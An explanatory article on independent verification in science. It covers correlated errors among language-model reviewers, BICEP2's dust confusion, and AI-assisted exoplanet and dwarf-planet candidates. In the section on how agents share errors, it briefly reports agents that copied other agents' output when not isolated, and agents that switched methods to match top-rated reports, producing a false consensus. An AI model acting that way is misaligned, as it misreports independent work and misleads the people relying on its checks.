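Rerunning a study's original code does little to confirm its conclusions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), for example, used agents to re-examine ten studies from a management journal, and the agents recovered the original estimates in all ten. The agents then varied choices such as which observations to include and how to calculate the uncertainty. For two of the studies, none of the alternatives that passed a validity check supported the published conclusion. An agent judged which alternatives were valid, so the result shows that those conclusions are fragile but doesn't prove them wrong.

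New code can also introduce errors. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), six models wrote code for one analysis task, and some left out files or read the years differently. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that independent runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about whether a hypothesis was supported. A conflicting reanalysis is therefore a reason to look further, because the original may be right.

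### The cost of a shared error

Suppose each of two checks gives a wrong answer with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checks always err together. The probability that both err is

P(both err) = p² + r p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both checks err by coincidence, and the second is the added probability from shared causes. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the probability that both err is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, compared with 0.01 for independent checks. Dividing by p gives p + r(1 − p), the probability that the second check errs when the first has, which is 0.55 here. A second check that is right 90 percent of the time overall would therefore miss the first check's error more than half the time.

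Greater accuracy does not easily make up for correlated errors. Halving each check's error rate p to 0.05 while the correlation r stays at 0.5 leaves a probability of 0.026 that both err. That is still higher than the 0.01 for two independent checks that each err one time in ten.

Two checks that err in different ways will usually disagree, which at least reveals a problem. It is more dangerous when both give the same wrong answer, and several teams have measured how often language models do this.

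### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same option when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random guessing.

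These rates make false agreement much more likely. If two checks are both wrong in 5.5 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those, they falsely agree in 3.3 percent of all cases. Independent checks that guess among three wrong answers would falsely agree in about 0.33 percent of cases.

Using a model from a different company makes a second check only a little more independent. On the HuggingFace data, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for factors such as accuracy. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong.

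Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues scored models against another model's answers, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models because shared mistakes counted as correct. An agent that vets another agent's candidates could accept too many of them for the same reason.

Some wrong answers attract many models, so a fair test of whether two models err independently has to account for that. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted models in general. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much one model's text helped a program compress the other's. After accounting for the general attraction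 of wrong answers, the remaining agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity in meaning had almost no effect (0.141 against 0.139). Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors by about half, although they have not yet tested whether teams chosen this way perform better.

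Adding more models does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of equal size and an average correlation of r, the average of their forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 3/(1 + 2r) independent ones. That comes to 1.2 for the three models and 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation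 of 0.2.

These figures come from tests on questions or forecasts instead of telescope data, so none of them is the value of r for two agents vetting a planet. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) comes closer because it tested whole programs. It repeated a 1986 study in which Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program independently. The programmers' versions failed together more often than chance would explain.

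The new experiment paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed a screen of 200 tests. In a further million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three. This fails when the points form a long, flat triangle, because a smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

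The extra programs were still useful. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio decide by majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst trio failed 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one member of a trio made, but not those that two members shared.

### How agents come to share errors

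Models from different companies may all prefer the same textbook method because their training texts overlap. Gao and Xiao gave 150 isolated agents the same ten years of stock-trading data and six questions. All 150 used the same type of regression, while 58 percent of the human teams in an earlier study had used a method that no agent chose. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference, so a second agent given the same prompt may repeat the first agent's choice of method.

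Shared software can have the same effect. All six repeat runs of Zhou's Cygnus X-1 analysis showed the same offset. They began with the same copy of the toolkit, although in five of them the agent also wrote its own tools. Zhou builds choices that are easy to get wrong into the toolkit's shared functions. This prevents careless mistakes, but any poor choice there affects every run.

A shared catalogue is easier to overlook than a shared model or shared code. If two agents take a star's radius from the same faulty entry, both will get the size of a planet orbiting that star wrong, even if their models and code differ. Their outputs will agree, but an auditor can find the shared source by comparing the inputs in the two decision records.

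An agent that knows another's conclusion may also copy it. In trial runs of Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents that were not isolated found and copied each other's output. In the main experiment, written reviews by other agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged, although 42 percent of the agents changed how they measured something. After the agents then read the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 percent among agents that settled on the same kind of measure.

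The agents switched methods for reasons that had little to do with the methods' merits, although the result looked like consensus. On the question about trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

### BICEP2 and the dust

*BICEP2 I* (2014) reported a swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, detected with BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole. Theory predicts such a pattern if the early universe expanded extremely fast, an episode called inflation, and produced gravitational waves. The telescope's 500 detectors, described in *BICEP2 II* (2014), all observed at a frequency of 150 gigahertz (GHz). Its maps were the deepest yet made on the scales of the pattern, and the signal was far too strong to be noise.

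Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern, because its grains line up with the magnetic field and emit polarized light. The BICEP2 team had considered this, and several models predicted too little dust to explain the signal. But *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) points out that these models were not claimed to be very reliable. A comparison with 100 GHz maps from an earlier telescope gave only modest evidence against dust.

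The Keck Array, a group of receivers similar to BICEP2 at the same site, observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, 150 GHz. Its results were statistically compatible with BICEP2's, and *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) finds no reason to trust either instrument more than the other. This agreement made a fault peculiar to BICEP2 unlikely, but it could not rule out dust, which would appear in both telescopes at that frequency.

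The European satellite Planck had mapped the polarization of the whole sky at seven frequencies up to 353 GHz. Dust is about 25 times as bright at 353 GHz as at 150 GHz, while a signal from the early universe would be equally strong at both frequencies in the units of these maps. In September 2014, *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission* (2014) reported enough dust around the BICEP2 field to explain the whole excess, but the measurement there was noisy.

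The two teams then compared their maps. Noise in one map is unrelated to noise in the other, so a pattern common to both must come from the sky. If dust dominated, the signal shared by the 150 and 353 GHz maps should be about 25 times as strong as the signal within the 150 GHz map. Ade and colleagues found a highly significant match and concluded that a substantial part of the signal was dust. They found no statistically significant evidence of gravitational waves, though the data allowed a weaker signal.

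Planck's maps of this patch were about twenty times noisier than the combined BICEP2 and Keck maps, but they were useful because dust and gravitational waves would produce different signals at 353 GHz. More observations at 150 GHz would have measured the pattern more precisely without showing its source.

### What the second team should see

The second team needs enough information to answer the same question, but not enough to know the expected answer.

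| Information | When to share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the exact quantity to measure | At the start | Different definitions can look like an error |
| Raw data, their hashes and known instrument faults | At the start | Both teams need to know which data they are testing |
| Position and predicted time of an event | At the start, if a telescope has to observe it | The observers need to know where and when to look |
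| Measured values, significance and favoured explanation | After the second team files its result | They invite copying |
| Code, intermediate files, prompts and logs | After the second team files its result | They pass on hidden choices |

Two analyses of the same data can disagree and both be correct if they define the measured quantity differently. In the trading data, Gao and Xiao found that volume rose by about 6 percent a year when agents measured it in dollars and fell by about 5 percent when they counted shares. When a second team reanalyzes a planet candidate, the first team can also hide the target among ordinary stars so that the second team does not know which star should show a transit.

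The checking agent should not be able to open the file containing the original result, because telling it to ignore the result is not enough. Gao and Xiao ran each agent in a sealed environment with read-only data. If the result is already public, the agent should not have access to the paper either. The second team should choose its own software. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons between agents should cover their whole configuration, including model, instructions, memory and tools.

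Both teams should file their final values and uncertainties before they compare anything. They should also agree in advance on how large a difference would count as a disagreement, because the usual error bars can hide a real disagreement or suggest a false one. In the Cygnus X-1 comparison, they made a real offset look acceptable. The BICEP2 and Keck results appeared to differ too much for two telescopes looking at the same sky, but the plotted error bars left out some of the scatter caused by noise combining with the signal. The teams simulated pairs of observations with the same sky and separate noise, and found that the real difference was normal.

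If the two results disagree, the report should give both original values before anyone revises them. The teams can compare their work step by step, from the number of photons or images to the final calculation, until they find where their analyses diverge. Changing only that step shows whether it explains the whole difference. Averaging the results would hide the disagreement. If one team corrects its analysis after the comparison, the resulting agreement is useful but is no longer independent confirmation. If neither team can find the cause, both values should stay in the published record.

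### When full independence costs too much

Few candidates can be checked by a new team with new software and a different telescope, so critics can reasonably object that requiring all three would leave most candidates unchecked. Agents have made some checks much cheaper. The reanalyses by Gao and Xiao cost 28 to 96 dollars per study. But agents have not made telescope time less scarce.

When resources are limited, the best check is one aimed at the most likely error. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are wrong, one because of faulty code, one because of noise and eight because of eclipsing binaries. A perfect check of the code would remove one and leave 9 wrong candidates among 99, or about 9 percent. Sharper images that revealed six of the eight binaries would leave 4 among 94, or about 4 percent, even if the same team took the images and used its old software for everything else.

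The Keck team could make such a check with its own telescope. In 2014 it operated two receivers at 95 GHz, and it planned to add 220 GHz the following year. The people, the site and much of the equipment stayed the same, but the new frequencies could help distinguish dust from an early-universe signal.

This approach depends on knowing which error is most likely. The BICEP2 team had thought of dust but had only weak evidence about how much there was. A team choosing a check should therefore consider the explanation it ruled out with the weakest data, as well as the one it thinks most likely. For an extraordinary claim, a broader check by outsiders is still worth the effort, because they may test an assumption the original team never thought to question.

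## Confirming planets around other stars

Astronomers know from long experience what can imitate a planet, so they usually know which errors a second check should target. In 2026 several amateurs used AI agents to find new planet candidates in public telescope archives. Nobody had confirmed any of them by late November, but some had passed several of the usual checks. The finder of one candidate, around the star TIC 4206066, had published the predicted times of the star's next dips in brightness before a space telescope began to observe them.

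### What else can dim a star

Light from a brighter star nearby makes an eclipse look shallower. The observed depth is the true depth multiplied by the eclipsing pair's share of the light in the measuring area. When one of two equal stars completely covers the other, the pair loses half its combined light. If the pair supplies a thousandth of the light in the measuring area, the telescope records a dip of 0.05 percent, the same dip that a planet about 2.4 times as wide as the Earth would cause by crossing the Sun.

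Each TESS pixel spans about 21 arcseconds of sky, roughly a ninetieth of the Moon's apparent width, so such blends are common. The table lists the main false positives and the observations that identify them.

| Cause of the dip | Test on existing data | New observation that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A small star crosses the target | Look for a second dip when the small star passes behind | Spectra that show the target swinging by kilometres per second |
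| Two stars eclipse each other in the same pixels | Compare alternate dips, and check whether the centre of light shifts | Sharper images during and outside the dip |
| A planet crosses a neighbouring star | Separate the two stars' light as far as the pixels allow | Brightness measurements of each star from the ground |
| The instrument | Check whether other stars dim at the same moment | Later data at the predicted time |

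An agent can run these tests with WATSON, an open program described in *Vetting TOI 175 new 4th transiting candidate*. It compares alternate dips, measures the signal in data with different sampling rates, and checks whether the light loss comes from the target's position. It also looks for signals at multiples and fractions of the period, which can reveal a wrong period. WATSON describes its tests as simplified versions of the official TESS checks, so passing them is not the same as passing the originals.

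Image processing can also alter the measured depth of a real dip, and with it the planet's estimated size. The *Condensed TESS Data Release Notes* from HEASARC, a NASA data archive, list two changes that can have this effect, one in how the software estimates the sky background and one in the values for how much light comes from the target. An auditor therefore needs to know which data release an agent used, as well as which star it examined.

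### From a community list to a confirmed planet

People outside the TESS team can propose a signal as a community TESS Object of Interest on ExoFOP, a public site where astronomers share follow-up work. If the TESS team vets and accepts the signal, it becomes an official TESS Object of Interest, or TOI. Neither label means that the signal comes from a real planet.

The distinction between a candidate and a planet easily gets lost. In *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, Wright (2026) writes that a NASA model has identified around 7,000 exoplanets, but NASA calls them candidates from a first run of the ExoMiner++ classifier. Catalogues can also keep an outdated label. The entry *TOI-4000 .01 (Exoplanet, Candidate)* (Raetz, 2026) still has "Candidate" in its title, although it includes a note that the object was reclassified as a false positive in December 2025.

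A real planet can also be listed under the wrong star. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4336 Overview* lists a confirmed planet around the star TOI-4336 A with a period of 16.34 days and a radius 2.14 times the Earth's. The same page lists a candidate around another star with a period of 16.32 days and a radius of 2.23 Earths. The two entries probably describe the same dips in starlight, so a program that counted rows in the archive would count one planet twice.

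Follow-up can require many observers even when the signal is strong. TESS recorded only one transit of TOI-4465 b, a planet that orbits its star about every 102 days. Each transit lasts about 12 hours, longer than the sky stays clear and dark at most sites. *NASA exoplanet-hunting spacecraft and citizen scientists discover a cool new alien world* describes how 24 amateurs in ten countries, together with professional observatories, observed a second transit. The object is about 1.25 times as wide as Jupiter, as are some small stars, but its mass, about six times Jupiter's, is far too low for a star.

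Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that confirmation is slow because there are very many candidates, astronomers compete for a few telescopes, and some stars are too faint for the necessary measurements. Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates* describes a 2026 search that produced about 10,000 new candidates and one confirmed planet. Hardegree-Ullman expects people to keep using AI tools for searching and basic vetting, but says the tools won't necessarily help with confirmation.

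### What a false-positive probability assumes

Statistical validation rests on a false-positive probability, the probability that something other than a planet around the target star caused the dips. Astronomers give each possible explanation a weight, equal to how common it is (its prior) multiplied by how well it predicts the observed dips (its likelihood). If P is the planet's weight and F the combined weight of all the other explanations, then

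false-positive probability = F / (P + F)

Suppose that among 100,000 similar stars, 20 have a transiting planet of about the right size and 10 have a background eclipsing binary that could produce a similar dip. Half of the planets would match the observed shape, but only one in 200 of the binaries would. P is 20 × 0.5 = 10, and F is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The false-positive probability is 0.05/10.05, or about 0.5 percent, which is below the usual threshold of 1 percent but above the stricter one of 0.1 percent.

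The same light curve can fail under different assumptions. If only 4 stars in 100,000 have such planets, P falls to 2 and the false-positive probability rises to 2.4 percent. The calculation also depends on the star's size and on a complete list of rival explanations. If the list covers only stars and planets, the result doesn't rule out noise, which probably accounted for about half of Kepler's weakest long-period candidates.

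The planet candidate around GJ 774 A, which came from a test of an AI agent, shows how much the definition of a false positive matters. GJ 774 A has a companion star, GJ 774 B, less than one TESS pixel away. *A sub-Earth-sized TESS planet candidate in the nearby M-dwarf binary GJ 774* reports a false-positive probability of 26 percent, mainly because the planet might orbit B. The program counts a planet around the wrong star as a false positive, so the probability that there is no planet at all is lower than 26 percent. The planet would be 0.70 times as wide as the Earth if it orbits A, and 0.79 times if it orbits B.

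A separate test favours star A as the planet's host. If the planet orbited B, B's light would have to dim by 1,089 parts per million, but the measured dimming is 109 ± 115 parts per million. However, the probability that the planet orbits A ranges from 59 to 97 percent, depending on how the analysis models the two stars' light. In the newest data, 40 percent of the missing light appears at B's position, and nobody has explained why. Unlike rerunning the same calculation, measuring the two stars separately from the ground would test B directly.

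RAVEN, a pipeline used for a large TESS search in 2026, applies the same search and validation procedure to more than 2.2 million stars. The sample includes only stars that are brighter than a set limit and well measured by Gaia, a European satellite that maps stars. This makes a badly modelled host star, like the one behind the K2-67 error, less likely. RAVEN could still omit a rival explanation or assign one the wrong prior probability.

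Like the TESS catalogue, the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TIC 206466666 Overview* labels a validated planet as confirmed. The planet, from the RAVEN search, is 2.15 times as wide as the Earth and has a 9.1-day orbit. If a hundred validated planets each had a false-positive probability of exactly 1 percent, about one would be a false positive. If binaries were five times as common as the calculation assumed, there would be about five false positives. An error in a shared assumption can therefore affect a whole catalogue, even if the code ran correctly for every star.

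### Finding the signals around TIC 4206066

Pavel Rabtsevich, a 28-year-old product manager in Spain, had no formal training in astronomy when he began looking for planets in September 2026. Wright reports that Rabtsevich gave TESS measurements of more than 126,000 stars to three AI tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and TypeSafe's Jev. The measurements were taken between November 2025 and early January 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka uzayda yeni bir gezegen adayı keşfetti* identifies the models used in Claude Code as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

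Claude ran a widely used algorithm that looks for regular dips, according to UA.News' *Claude AI model finds two exoplanet candidates for specialist in Spain*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Rabtsevich told Wright that he repeatedly pushed the models to improve their methods, chose the tests, and decided which results to keep. A full audit would therefore need to cover his choices as well as the agents'.

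The search led to TIC 4206066, a star about 116 light-years away. Cybernews' *Claude Code may have found a planet hiding in NASA's data* reports that the star dims by roughly 0.05 percent for about two hours every 3.18 days. Rabtsevich calculated that a planet causing these dips would be about 1.4 times as wide as Earth. He also found a weaker signal that repeats every 11.13 days.

Readers can check the planet's size with the transit formula. The square root of the 0.0005 dip is about 0.022, so the planet would be 2.2 percent as wide as its star. For the planet to be 1.4 times as wide as the Earth, the star has to be about 0.57 times as wide as the Sun, but Wright calls the star "a little smaller than our own Sun". If it were 0.9 times as wide as the Sun, the same dip would mean a planet about 2.2 times as wide as the Earth. Wright's description may be loose, but an auditor would want to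 see which stellar radius the code used.

The two periods also need a check. To the precision given, 11.13 days is exactly 3.5 times 3.18 days, so two cycles of the weaker signal last as long as seven of the stronger one. This may be a coincidence, and two planets could have such periods. But if every other dip of the weaker signal falls on a dip of the stronger one, half the evidence for the second planet could come from the stronger signal. Removing the 3.18-day dips from the data and measuring the remaining 11.13-day dips one at a time would show whether it does.

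### What 74 analyses could establish

Rabtsevich then found dips with the same period in TESS data from 2018 and 2020. *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA* (2026) reports that he counted 23 dips across the three sets of data. A TESS sector, the period for which the satellite watches one strip of sky, lasts about 27 days (Tey, 2023). Three sectors have room for about 25 dips, so 23 is plausible given gaps in the data.

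He ran 74 analyses in about two weeks to check for nearby stars, instrument faults and other effects that imitate transits, and the agents produced more than 1,000 scripts. Cybernews reports that Codex and separate AI sessions reviewed parts of the work. These reviews could catch coding mistakes, although language models from different companies often make the same errors. Reading 1,000 scripts at ten minutes each would take a person more than four working weeks, longer than the whole investigation, so an auditor would have to select the scripts that affect the main result.

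In one analysis, Rabtsevich gave Claude two of the three sets of data and asked it to predict when the dips would occur in the third. Kiến Thức's *Dùng Claude AI, người đàn ông tìm thấy ứng viên hành tinh* reports that he repeated this for every combination and that the predictions matched the observations each time.

Matching the times of dips over several years requires a precise period. A signal with a 3.18-day period repeats about 570 times between the observations of late 2020 and late 2025, so an error of one minute in the period would shift the predicted dips by more than nine hours. Small timing errors in the data also matter. The TESS release notes describe a timestamp correction that puts all data from Sectors 1 to 36, including the 2018 and 2020 observations, on a consistent time system. An agent that mixed old and new versions of the data could introduce a small offset.

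The test was weaker than a prediction of future data, because Rabtsevich had seen the dips in all three sets before he hid any of them from the model. If the dips had been missing in 2018, he would probably have stopped studying the star and never run the test. The older data still count as evidence, since the original search had not used them. His first look at them was the most informative moment, and a decision record would show what he had predicted before he opened the files.

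Rabtsevich published a preprint on Zenodo, a public repository, on 25 September. According to Kiến Thức, he later withdrew a statistical claim from the report after realising he had overstated its certainty. An auditor would want both versions of the report, because people may already have repeated the original claim. MetroToday's *Claude cerca due nuovi mondi, ma la prova decisiva deve arrivare* (2026) reports that the published materials include the data and code, with no claim that either signal has been statistically validated.

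### The TESS team's analysis and a possible second star

TESS astronomers ran their own analysis and added both signals to the official list of planet candidates, according to UA.News. This check by much more experienced people makes it less likely that the signals came from a mistake in Rabtsevich's scripts. But both analyses used data from the same telescope, so something else in the same pixels that mimics a planet could pass both.

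Claude also tested the signals with an open search program by Michelle Kunimoto of the University of British Columbia, who warned that AI tools have brought an influx of papers with low-quality candidates. An agent chose how to run the program, so this test is less independent than the TESS team's analysis.

The published materials don't establish whether TIC 4206066 has a companion star too close for the available images to separate. MetroToday reports that such a star is one of the remaining explanations for the 3.18-day signal. Even if the planet is real, a companion would change its estimated radius. If the companion is as bright as the target and the planet orbits the target, half the light comes from a star that doesn't dim. The true transit depth is then twice the observed depth, and the estimated radius rises by a factor of √2, from 1.4 to about 2.0 Earth radii.

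The change is larger if the planet orbits a faint companion. Suppose the companion supplies 5 percent of the light. It would have to dim by 1 percent to produce the observed dip of 0.05 percent, so the planet would be a tenth as wide as the companion. If the companion is 0.3 times as wide as the Sun, the planet is about 3.3 times as wide as Earth. If the companion is a pair of eclipsing stars, there may be no planet.

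### The test in November 2026

Rabtsevich asked for new TESS observations, and the mission approved the request as discretionary programme number 100. TESS was due to measure the star every two minutes during Sector 110, from 31 October to 26 November. The telescope was already going to observe that part of the sky, and MetroToday reports that it also records the whole field every 200 seconds. The approval gave Rabtsevich about 60 measurements per two-hour dip instead of 36, but it did not mean the mission had judged the planet to be real.

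Before the observations began, he published a protocol dated 6 October. It predicts nine dips for the 3.18-day signal and three for the 11.13-day signal, and sets rules for processing and judging the data. It lists four possible outcomes, including insufficient data. Because the predictions came first, neither he nor the agents could adjust them to fit the new dips. They could still choose a favourable way of processing the data, unless the protocol covers every choice that affects the result.

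The observations were still running on 22 November, according to MetroToday. Libero's *L'IA potrebbe aver trovato due pianeti sconosciuti*, which also draws on Nature's report, says an answer was expected in December or January. In late November, therefore, no published result supported or contradicted the predictions.

A match would be good evidence against chance, however many stars the original search covered, because Rabtsevich fixed the predicted times in advance. A signal in the new data with the right period but unrelated timing would have only about a 1 in 38 chance of falling within an hour of the predicted time.

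Sector 110 will also provide limited evidence. If all dips are equally clear, nine of them would give a combined signal √(9/23), or about 63 percent, as strong as the 23 already found, which may be enough to detect the stronger signal. Three dips provide much less evidence for the weaker one, so failing to find it might only mean that the data are too noisy. If the data are clean and the telescope could easily detect dips of the expected depth, their absence would count strongly against a planet.

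Even a perfect match with the predicted times would not show that the object is a planet, because eclipsing stars produce dips just as regularly. In a similar test already done on GJ 774, data from 2026 showed dips at the times predicted from earlier observations, and none of 105 scrambled versions of the new data had dips as deep. The match did not show which star the planet orbits, because the new data came from the same telescope, which has large pixels.

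A useful next step for TIC 4206066 would be to take a sharper image and look for a close companion. A telescope on the ground could also check whether any of the fainter neighbours it can separate from the target loses a large part of its light, which would not require detecting a dip of 0.05 percent.

Spectra would test the remaining possibilities. A star with a fifth of the Sun's mass on a 3.18-day orbit would make a host of 0.6 solar masses swing by about 34 kilometres per second, so a few spectra could rule out such a companion. A planet three times as massive as the Earth would make the host swing by just under 2 metres per second. Measuring that requires a very precise instrument and a fairly quiet star. A swing of this size repeating every 3.18 days would give the planet's mass and provide evidence independent of the depth of the dips.

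### Two searches with OpenAI's tools

OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* describes two other searches by amateurs, one of whom, Kevin Bond, is an engineer at OpenAI. The company has an interest in presenting its tools well, so the checks by outside astronomers matter more than its description of the searches. 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026) dates OpenAI's post to 24 November.

Bond used Codex to compare published search methods and combine them in a program. One agent scanned the light curves of about 100,000 stars that the Kepler telescope had observed, and another ran more detailed checks on the signals it found. The search flagged more than 200 signals, 10 of them from known planets. OpenAI says these ten gave Bond confidence in the program. They show that it can find some planets, but measuring its completeness, the share of planets it finds, also requires a count of all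 the known planets around the 100,000 stars.

Two signals stood out. KIC 5689121, a cool star about half as wide as the Sun, dims every 13.8 days, consistent with a planet about 2.4 times as wide as Earth. The fainter star KIC 6691030 dims every 4.8 days, consistent with a planet smaller than Neptune. An astronomer at the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, found both signals again in the Kepler data. Vishal Gajjar of the institute says the initial checks are encouraging and that follow-up observations will provide more information.

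How much this second search adds depends on how the astronomer ran it. OpenAI calls it an independent search, while 凤凰网 describes it as a rerun, which would repeat any coding error in Bond's program. OpenAI's wording deserves more weight because 凤凰网 based its article on OpenAI's post. The number of stars searched also matters. If the astronomer checked only two stars and found both signals, the two searches would agree completely. If the astronomer checked all 200 and found only two signals, that would suggest most of the others are weak. In either case, both searches used the same Kepler data.

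Ethan Byrd, who founded the email company Primitive, tried several AI models before choosing Astra. It reviewed published methods, wrote the search software and ran initial checks on promising signals. Byrd searched observations of about 19 million stars from TESS and other public archives, and the first pass produced 49 candidates. He has sent one of the strongest to TESS researchers, who have not yet analysed it further, and two more await submission.

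Bond's program flagged about one signal for every 500 stars, while Byrd's first pass kept one candidate for every 390,000. The lower rate does not show that Byrd's candidates are better or that his stars have fewer planets, because the two searches used different data and may have applied different thresholds. A "signal" in one account also may not have passed the same checks as a "candidate" in the other. Injecting the same artificial planets into both sets of data would give a fairer comparison.

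The table shows how far each candidate had progressed by late November 2026. "New data" means data that the original search did not use, including older observations.

| Candidate | Vetted | Found again in the same data | Seen in new data | Confirmed by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC 4206066, 3.18-day signal | By Rabtsevich with agents, and by the TESS team | By the TESS team | In 2018 and 2020 data; Sector 110 result pending | No |
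| TIC 4206066, 11.13-day signal | By the same people, with weaker evidence | By the TESS team | Weaker support in 2018 and 2020 data; Sector 110 result pending | No |
| KIC 5689121 and KIC 6691030 | By Bond's second agent; initial checks at the SETI Institute | By a SETI Institute astronomer | None reported | No |
| Byrd's submitted candidate | Initial checks with Astra; TESS team's analysis pending | None reported | None reported | No |
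| Byrd's other 48 first-pass candidates | Initial checks on promising signals | None reported | None reported | No |
| GJ 774 A | Yes, but the host star remains uncertain | The official TESS search had also flagged it | In 2026 TESS data, at the predicted times | No |

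## Confirming moving objects in the Solar System

An object in our Solar System can be easier to confirm than a planet around another star. Confirming the planet often means waiting for time on a scarce instrument, but a telescope may have photographed the Solar System object years ago without anyone noticing. Software links a few faint points into an orbit, which shows where the object should appear in those older images. In November 2026, three amateurs who had searched with Claude's help reported a possible dwarf planet based on this kind of evidence. A professional astronomer had announced another candidate a few weeks earlier.

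### Linking points of light into an orbit

A survey telescope photographs the same field several times, and software subtracts a reference image to remove the stars and galaxies, leaving a list of points, each with a time and two coordinates on the sky. Some are asteroids, and others are cosmic rays, noise or the remains of badly subtracted stars. Kevin Napier, who wrote a linking program with Matthew Holman at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, compares the next step, linking the points, to connecting dots. He explains in *Potential new dwarf planet found by Harvard astrophysicists* (2026) that enough connected dots give an estimate of an object's orbit around the Sun.

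Six numbers describe an orbit: its size, its shape, three angles that orient it in space, and the object's place along it. Three points supply six coordinates, so software can often find an orbit that passes through three unrelated points. A fourth point is the first real test of whether the points belong to the same object. If each night leaves 1,000 unexplained points, three nights give a billion possible triples. If one triple in a million fits a plausible orbit, the search produces 1,000 false links. If each false orbit then has a 1 percent chance of passing close to an unrelated point on any later night, an average of ten remain after the fourth night and 0.1 after the fifth.

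Both objects announced in 2026 lie in front of the Milky Way. Holman says in Scripps News' *Astronomers make startling discovery of a possible dwarf planet beyond Pluto* that people don't usually search there because so many stars make moving objects hard to find. Crowded fields also raise the risk of false links, since badly subtracted stars add spurious points.

### Looking for the object in older images

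As the Earth moves, a nearby object appears to shift against the stars more than a distant one does, so a few weeks of positions give a fair idea of its distance. Those positions reveal much less about the object's own motion. An object 79 astronomical units (au) away, or 79 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, appears to swing about 0.7 degrees to either side each year because the Earth moves. At that distance, the orbital motion of the object found with Claude adds only about 0.4 degrees a year. If the estimate of that motion were off by 1 percent, the object's predicted position 12 years earlier would be off by nearly 3 arcminutes, about a tenth of the Moon's width. Against the Milky Way, thousands of stars can lie that close to the predicted position.

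GeekRadar's *Thirteen archive images helped trace a dwarf planet candidate* (2026) points out that old images are especially informative because orbits that all fit the recent positions drift apart when traced backwards. One correct match in an old image therefore eliminates nearly all of them, and the remaining orbits give a more precise prediction for the next image. A false orbit usually fails soon, because unrelated points are unlikely to lie along its path. Images that were sensitive enough to show the object but don't show it count against the orbit, so a report should list them too.

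When astronomers find a known object in images taken before its discovery, they call it a precovery. New objects can also be discovered in archives. *Astronomers Discover Mysterious New World at Edge of the Solar System* (Sandberg, 2025) describes how Sihao Cheng and two collaborators used a computational search to find the distant object 2017 OF201 in a telescope database. They described the work in a preprint, and the Minor Planet Center confirmed the discovery in May 2025.

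### What the Minor Planet Center requires

The Minor Planet Center (MPC) collects positions of small Solar System bodies for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). According to an amateur asteroid hunter in Meteorite Times' *Hunting rocks that haven’t fallen yet*, a report contains the object's coordinates, its brightness and the time of each observation. In that project, professional astronomers review the reports and choose which to submit.

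The centre compares the reported positions with those of known objects. It normally gives a new provisional designation only when positions from at least two nights fit one orbit and match nothing in its catalogue, because the short path seen in one night fits too many orbits. The centre can apply these tests regardless of how the software found the positions, so an agent's discovery has to meet the same standard as anyone else's.

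A designation encodes a date and a count. In 2026 ED138, Holman's object, the E stands for the first half of March. KSMU's *Astro Brief* (2026) explains that D138 marks it as the 3,454th object of that half-month. The date refers to when the object was observed, months before Holman noticed it in October.

An object can have a designation before astronomers know its orbit well. According to the astronomy site Universe Today, 1,006 objects beyond Neptune have orbits good enough for a permanent number, and more than 4,000 have only provisional designations. Astronomers can lose a real object if its predicted position becomes too uncertain for them to know where to look.

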